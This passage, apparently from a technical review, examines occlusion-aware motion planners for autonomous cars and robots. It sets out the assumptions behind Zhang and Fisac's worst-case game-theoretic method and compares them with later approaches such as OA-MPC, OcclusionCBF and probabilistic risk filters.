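The baseline stays behind the truck at constant speed because it must approve the whole manoeuvre in advance, which by a rough calculation requires about 157 m of empty oncoming lane. If the truck is 10 m long and the ego vehicle is 5 m long and starts 10 m behind, the ego vehicle has to gain 25 m on the truck to clear it. At full acceleration up to the speed limit, this takes about 4.1 s, during which the ego vehicle covers 74.5 m and an oncoming car at 20 m/s covers 82.5 m. The new planner can start with much less empty lane because it doesn't have to commit to passing the truck until it has seen more.

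### How strong the evidence is

Zhang and Fisac ran the new planner five times across three scenes and compared it with one type of baseline. The runs illustrate the intended behaviour and show that the planner can make progress where this baseline does not, but they can't show how often the planner would fail. Zhang and Fisac give no collision rates, and they chose when the hidden cars would appear, so the cars didn't follow the worst-case strategy that the theory allows.

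A harder test of a planner like Zhang and Fisac's would search for the hidden car that causes the most trouble. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, ran such a search on eight traffic scenes from Waymo's public driving data. They looked for the hidden trajectory that would leave the ego vehicle worst off even after its best response. In six scenes, they found a trajectory that would cause a collision if the ego vehicle kept its original course, but the ego vehicle could avoid the collision by reacting. In the other two, their limited search found no legal trajectory that led to a collision.

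Perception is also easier in the simulations than on a road. The planner works out which areas are visible, but the simulator gives it the true position and speed of every visible vehicle. A real car may detect a partly hidden vehicle late or misjudge its speed.

The vehicle model is also a simple one, a *double integrator*, in which the planner directly sets the acceleration along and across the road, and this determines speed and position. Firoozi and colleagues point out that the simulations depend on this linear model. A stationary car could slide sideways in the model, whereas a real car has to roll forwards or backwards to change lanes. The approximation is reasonable while the car points almost straight along the road. It matters most for overtaking, where the escape may require a quick return to the other lane.

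Zhang and Fisac report no computing times, so it is unclear whether the planner could finish each search within the half-second between waypoints. They also did not test it on a real vehicle. In *OcclusionCBF*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a later method for hidden obstacles in randomised trials against five baselines and on hardware, with computing times measured in milliseconds.

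## What the guarantee assumes and how later work responds

The proof of Theorem 1 leaves little to dispute, so objections to the method concern its assumptions. The method assumes that hidden road users stay within known limits, that the ego vehicle faces only one of them at a time, that sensing is perfect, and that the model of how both vehicles move is accurate.

### Hidden road users who break the limits

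Zhang and Fisac claim safety only within the operational design domain. Their method handles a road user whose position is unknown, but not one who exceeds the limits the designers set.

In the junction example, the ego vehicle needed 18.4 m of empty cross street, assuming nobody drove faster than 15 m/s. The planner would therefore have approved a crossing with a hidden car 20 m away. If that car were travelling at 20 m/s, it would arrive after 1 second, before the ego vehicle had cleared the lane, which takes 1.22 s. Designers can account for this driver by raising the assumed limit to 20 m/s, but the ego vehicle then needs 24.5 m of empty street before every such crossing.

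Leaving out a kind of behaviour is harder to fix than setting a limit too low. If the designers place hidden traffic only in lanes and only in the legal direction, raising the assumed top speed will not account for a cyclist riding the wrong way or a child running out between parked cars. The rules of the game also exclude motion after a collision. A pursuer that hits an obstacle loses, and Zhang and Fisac call the rest of its planned motion "physically meaningless", but a real car that clips a parked van can carry on into the junction.

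Later planners make different assumptions about hidden traffic. Nyberg and colleagues promise to avoid hidden traffic only if it is "rule-compliant". Firoozi and colleagues assume nothing about a hidden person except a top speed, so the person may move in any direction. This covers more behaviour but makes the robot more cautious. In their simulations, the robot kept further from hidden regions as the assumed top speed rose from 0.3 to 0.6 m/s.

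Earlier observations can narrow down where a hidden road user might be. Tan and colleagues generated possible hidden vehicles and pedestrians in recorded traffic scenes, then discarded those that earlier sensor frames ruled out. Using twenty earlier frames instead of one left about 18% fewer candidates on average, with reductions ranging from 5% to 35% between scenes. The method only removes candidates, so it can't reveal a kind of road user that the designers left out.

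### Two hidden cars at once

Zhang and Fisac assume that at most one unobserved pursuer exists during the game. The assumption matters because the safe escape can depend on where the pursuer is. If cars are at both L and R, neither swerve is safe, even though the ego vehicle could escape from either car alone.

They reply that the ego vehicle plays the game against one hidden road user in each planning cycle. It treats any others as moving obstacles and avoids their entire forward reachable sets. In the L/R case, the planner might play the game against the car at L and treat the possible car at R as an obstacle. It then can't rely on swerving right, and swerving left fails against the car at L. The ego vehicle stays safe but gains nothing from the game, because the planner has to slow down earlier, as a set-based planner would.

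The reply works better when the hidden regions are separate and one of them matters most. For example, a car overtaking a truck could play the game against oncoming traffic while avoiding everything that might come out of a side road.

One hidden stretch of road can hold two cars. The second car could be anywhere the first could be, so a planner that avoids the second car's whole reachable set also avoids the first's, and it has no advantage over a set-based method. To keep its advantage, the planner must either assume one car per hidden stretch or have an escape that works against every car that may be hidden there.

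Such an escape often exists. A car that can still stop before a junction, or drop back behind a truck, is safe from any number of cars ahead. The planner can be unsafe when it relies on braking to escape a car in one hidden position and on accelerating to escape a car in another, because there could be a car in both. The planner in the T-junction test combines these two escapes, so its guarantee there depends on there being only one pursuer.

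### Several drivers with their own aims

Gupta and Fridovich-Keil object that the game has only two players, who are adversaries, whereas a real occlusion can involve several drivers who mean no harm. They also say the method has exponential complexity and can't run in real time.

The point about complexity applies to the exact capture basin. Describing two cars on a flat road takes eight numbers, two for each car's position and two for its velocity. A grid with 50 values for each number has 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, points. The 2021 planner avoids this calculation, and without computing times for the planner, the claim that it can't run in real time remains untested.

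In Gupta and Fridovich-Keil's alternative, every driver tries to minimise a cost. The cost includes penalties for being far from the goal, leaving the middle of the lane, departing from a preferred speed and coming within 3 m of another vehicle. Their solver looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no driver could lower their own cost by changing only their own strategy. It works as follows:

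1. It starts with a rough trajectory for every vehicle and works out when the vehicles would be hidden from one another.
2. It replaces the equations of motion with linear approximations and the costs with quadratic ones, which are accurate near those trajectories.
3. It solves this simpler game backwards from the end. While the vehicles are hidden, each driver follows actions fixed when the hidden period began. While they are visible, each driver reacts to the current state.
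4. It moves the trajectories a small way towards the solution and repeats the process until they settle.

In step 3, the solver uses the expected cost of each period as the final cost of the period before it. A driver behind a truck therefore accounts for what will happen once the view opens. The time needed to solve each simplified game grows with the cube of the number of state variables, so doubling that number multiplies the time by about eight.

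The solver converged in all 75 runs of an overtaking scenario with three vehicles and in all 94 runs of an intersection where a bus blocked the view. When overtaking, the car drove more boldly than one that could never see the oncoming car but more cautiously than one that could see through the truck. Gupta and Fridovich-Keil report how many iterations the solver needed but not how many seconds, so these runs don't demonstrate real-time performance either.

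This approach gives up the worst-case guarantee. The solver finds only a local approximation to an equilibrium, and Gupta and Fridovich-Keil have no proof that it always converges. Even an exact equilibrium would protect the ego vehicle only from drivers whose behavior matches their assumed cost functions. The model also requires that either all vehicles can see one another or none can.

The solver's greatest limitation for this problem is that it must be given the number of drivers and where each one starts, including the hidden ones. It can compute how two drivers who know about each other should behave while a truck blocks their view, but it can't help a driver who doesn't know whether anyone is behind the truck.

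### What the sensors miss

The definition of the field of view already allows for some sensor weaknesses. If a lidar becomes unreliable beyond 60 m, for example, the designers can end the field of view there.

The guarantee doesn't help if the detector misses a pedestrian 10 m away in plain sight, because the planner then treats the pedestrian's position as free.

Late detection also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the ego vehicle in the junction example takes 0.3 s to detect a car and react. At 10 m/s, it travels 3 m in that time, so it must decide whether to stop when it is 9.25 m from the lane instead of 6.25 m. If it then crosses, it needs about 1.52 s to clear the lane, and it needs 22.9 m of empty street instead of 18.4 m. A designer who knows the longest possible delay can include it in the calculation.

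In later work, Kim and colleagues enlarge the hidden regions to allow for errors in perception and in the robot's estimate of its own position. Nyberg and colleagues assume perfect perception but suggest shrinking the field of view slightly, so that the planner treats some visible areas as hidden. They note that the guarantee would hold only if the enlarged hidden sets contained every possible state. A small margin at the edge of the view wouldn't cover a pedestrian whom the detector misses in the middle.

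### How the vehicles move

Firoozi and colleagues say that the 2021 method is limited to linear models of motion, while their planner, OA-MPC, is not. The criticism is fair for the simulated planner, but Theorem 1 allows any model with bounded motion in which each sequence of controls leads to exactly one trajectory. Realistic car models can meet these conditions. The linear model makes the computation easier because it gives simple formulas for the escapes and danger zones.

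OA-MPC models a wheeled robot that must turn before it can move in a new direction. The method finds the edges of hidden regions from jumps in the lidar's distance readings, then computes all the places a hidden person could walk to from there. The robot must avoid all of those places while it is moving, so OA-MPC does not use the 2021 idea of choosing an escape after detection.

Every OA-MPC plan ends with the robot at rest. A new scan can only shrink the region where a hidden person could be at a given future time. The robot can therefore always follow the rest of its previous plan and then stay stopped, so it never runs out of permitted plans.

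This proof depends on exempting a stopped robot from the rule against collisions. Firoozi and colleagues argue that a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car is unlikely to suffer a major injury and is at fault. This argument is reasonable for a small indoor robot, but much less so for a car that has stopped in the oncoming lane.

Firoozi and colleagues tested OA-MPC on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot took wider turns around blind corners than it did with a planner that ignored hidden people. In simulation, planning took 37 milliseconds on average and at most 61, within the planner's time step of 100 milliseconds.

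A safety proof can fail if its model of motion is inaccurate. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, tested their own version of OA-MPC on a car in the CARLA simulator, using a simple linear model of the car's position and speed. In three settings with 50 trials each, the planner avoided collisions in 94%, 90% and 82% of trials. Wang and colleagues attributed some of the collisions to the inaccurate model. Planners based on a double integrator, including the one Zhang and Fisac simulated, could fail in the same way.

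### Planning for what the car will see

Nyberg and colleagues' planner keeps the idea that a plan should account for what the car will see later. Every 0.2 seconds, it builds a tree of possible speed profiles covering the next 5 seconds. At each of the tree's five levels, the planner extends every surviving profile in 128 ways, then keeps only the one with the lowest penalty in each of 32 speed ranges. It penalises jerky motion and departures from a target speed of 15 m/s.

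Each branch must also pass two tests. In the "hope" test, it must avoid a collision if visible traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden region. In the "prepare" test, the car must have a fallback at the end of the branch that avoids a collision for anything other road users could do from then on. This test bases the hidden set on what the car expects to have seen by then.

The planner checks the first part of the plan, which the car will drive, more strictly than the rest. That part and its fallback must together avoid everything hidden traffic could do from the present moment. As long as the other assumptions hold, the car will still have an escape even if the planner wrongly forecasts what the car will be able to see. Zhang and Fisac's check of the next waypoint lacks this protection.

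In return, the planner gives up the choice of escape, so it would reject the L/R case.

The crest simulation couldn't show how much of a disadvantage that is, because the car could only change its speed along a single lane. Braking was the right response to anything ahead, so a choice of escapes would have made no difference. The car could brake at 5 m/s², and its fallback allowed a 0.2 s delay before braking, so it had to slow to about 11.3 m/s to be able to stop within the 15 m it could see. A version of the planner that ignored occlusions couldn't stop in time.

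Nyberg and colleagues draw on Fisac's later work on safety filters. They cite the survey by Hsu, Hu and Fisac to argue that a planner should anticipate when its safety filter will intervene, because unanticipated interventions can be uncomfortable or inefficient. They also discuss a 2022 planner by Hu, Nakamura and Fisac that does this, but note that it handles only road users the vehicle can already see.

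### Filtering another controller's commands

OcclusionCBF, the method by Kim and colleagues, filters the commands from whatever controller the robot already uses and doesn't plan a route itself. It changes a command only if that command would leave the robot without a backup manoeuvre, and then substitutes the closest command that keeps one available.

To check the backup, the filter encloses each hidden region in a polygon and expands the polygon at the top speed assumed for hidden obstacles. It then simulates the backup manoeuvre while the polygons grow. The robot must stay outside all of them and finish in a state from which it can remain safe.

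Like the 2021 method, OcclusionCBF checks whether the robot could still escape if someone appeared. The answer depends on the robot's speed as well as its distance from the hidden region, because a faster robot needs more room. But the filter checks one backup against everything hidden obstacles could do, so it doesn't use the robot's ability to choose a response after detection. It is therefore more cautious than the 2021 theory requires, but it can protect the robot from several hidden obstacles at once.

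Kim and colleagues tested simulated robots with a top speed of 1 m/s, using 100 random scenarios for each setting. With 30 moving obstacles, a wheeled robot completed its route in 86% of trials. With 50 obstacles, a robot modelled as a double integrator did so in 70%. These were the best results among the methods that strictly enforced their constraints. Each update took 1.6 to 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 69 to 187 for OA-MPC.

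The method has a safety proof, but the other trials still ended in a collision or left the robot with no permitted command. The proof assumes that the robot still has a valid backup manoeuvre after every sensor update, but in practice an update can invalidate it. The proof also assumes that the filter checks every instant of the manoeuvre, when it actually checks only a sample of instants.

In a test with real robots, a wall hid one robot from another at a crossing. With a filter that considered only visible obstacles, the robot reacted too late and collided. With OcclusionCBF, it steered away from the hidden area before it detected the other robot, and reached its goal.

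### The extensions Zhang and Fisac proposed

One of the three extensions Zhang and Fisac suggested would handle several road users by combining the solutions of smaller games, since one game with everyone in it would take too long to solve. This is difficult because winning each game separately doesn't guarantee an escape from both cars, as the L/R case shows.

They also proposed extending the analysis to the sensors' physical limits and failures. In the game, a camera that might fail would act like an occlusion that could appear at any moment, so the ego vehicle would need an escape it could carry out without the camera.

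Their third proposal was to estimate the probability of hidden traffic, for example from how busy the road has been. Wang and colleagues developed a probabilistic method that replaces the worst-case requirement. The designers choose a tolerable risk ε, and the car must keep its probability of avoiding a collision over a set period at or above 1 − ε. The method estimates this probability, Ψ, by simulating many possible futures in which the car cruises until it sees a pedestrian and then brakes. If Ψ falls too low, the controller must choose an acceleration that satisfies

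dΨ/dt ≥ −α(Ψ − (1 − ε)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When Ψ is below 1 − ε, the right-hand side is positive, so the probability of staying safe has to rise.

In one CARLA test, pedestrians stepped out from behind a parked truck and the tolerance ε was 0.1. The car had a collision in one of 50 trials, a rate within the tolerance but far too high for a real road. It took 26.9 seconds on average, while a simple controller that braked whenever it estimated any risk took 55.5 seconds and had no collisions. The result depends on knowing when pedestrians tend to appear, because Wang and colleagues used the same pedestrian model to estimate the risk and to run the test.

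Zhang and Fisac's proposal is more limited, because their planner would use probabilities only to choose among trajectories that pass the worst-case test.
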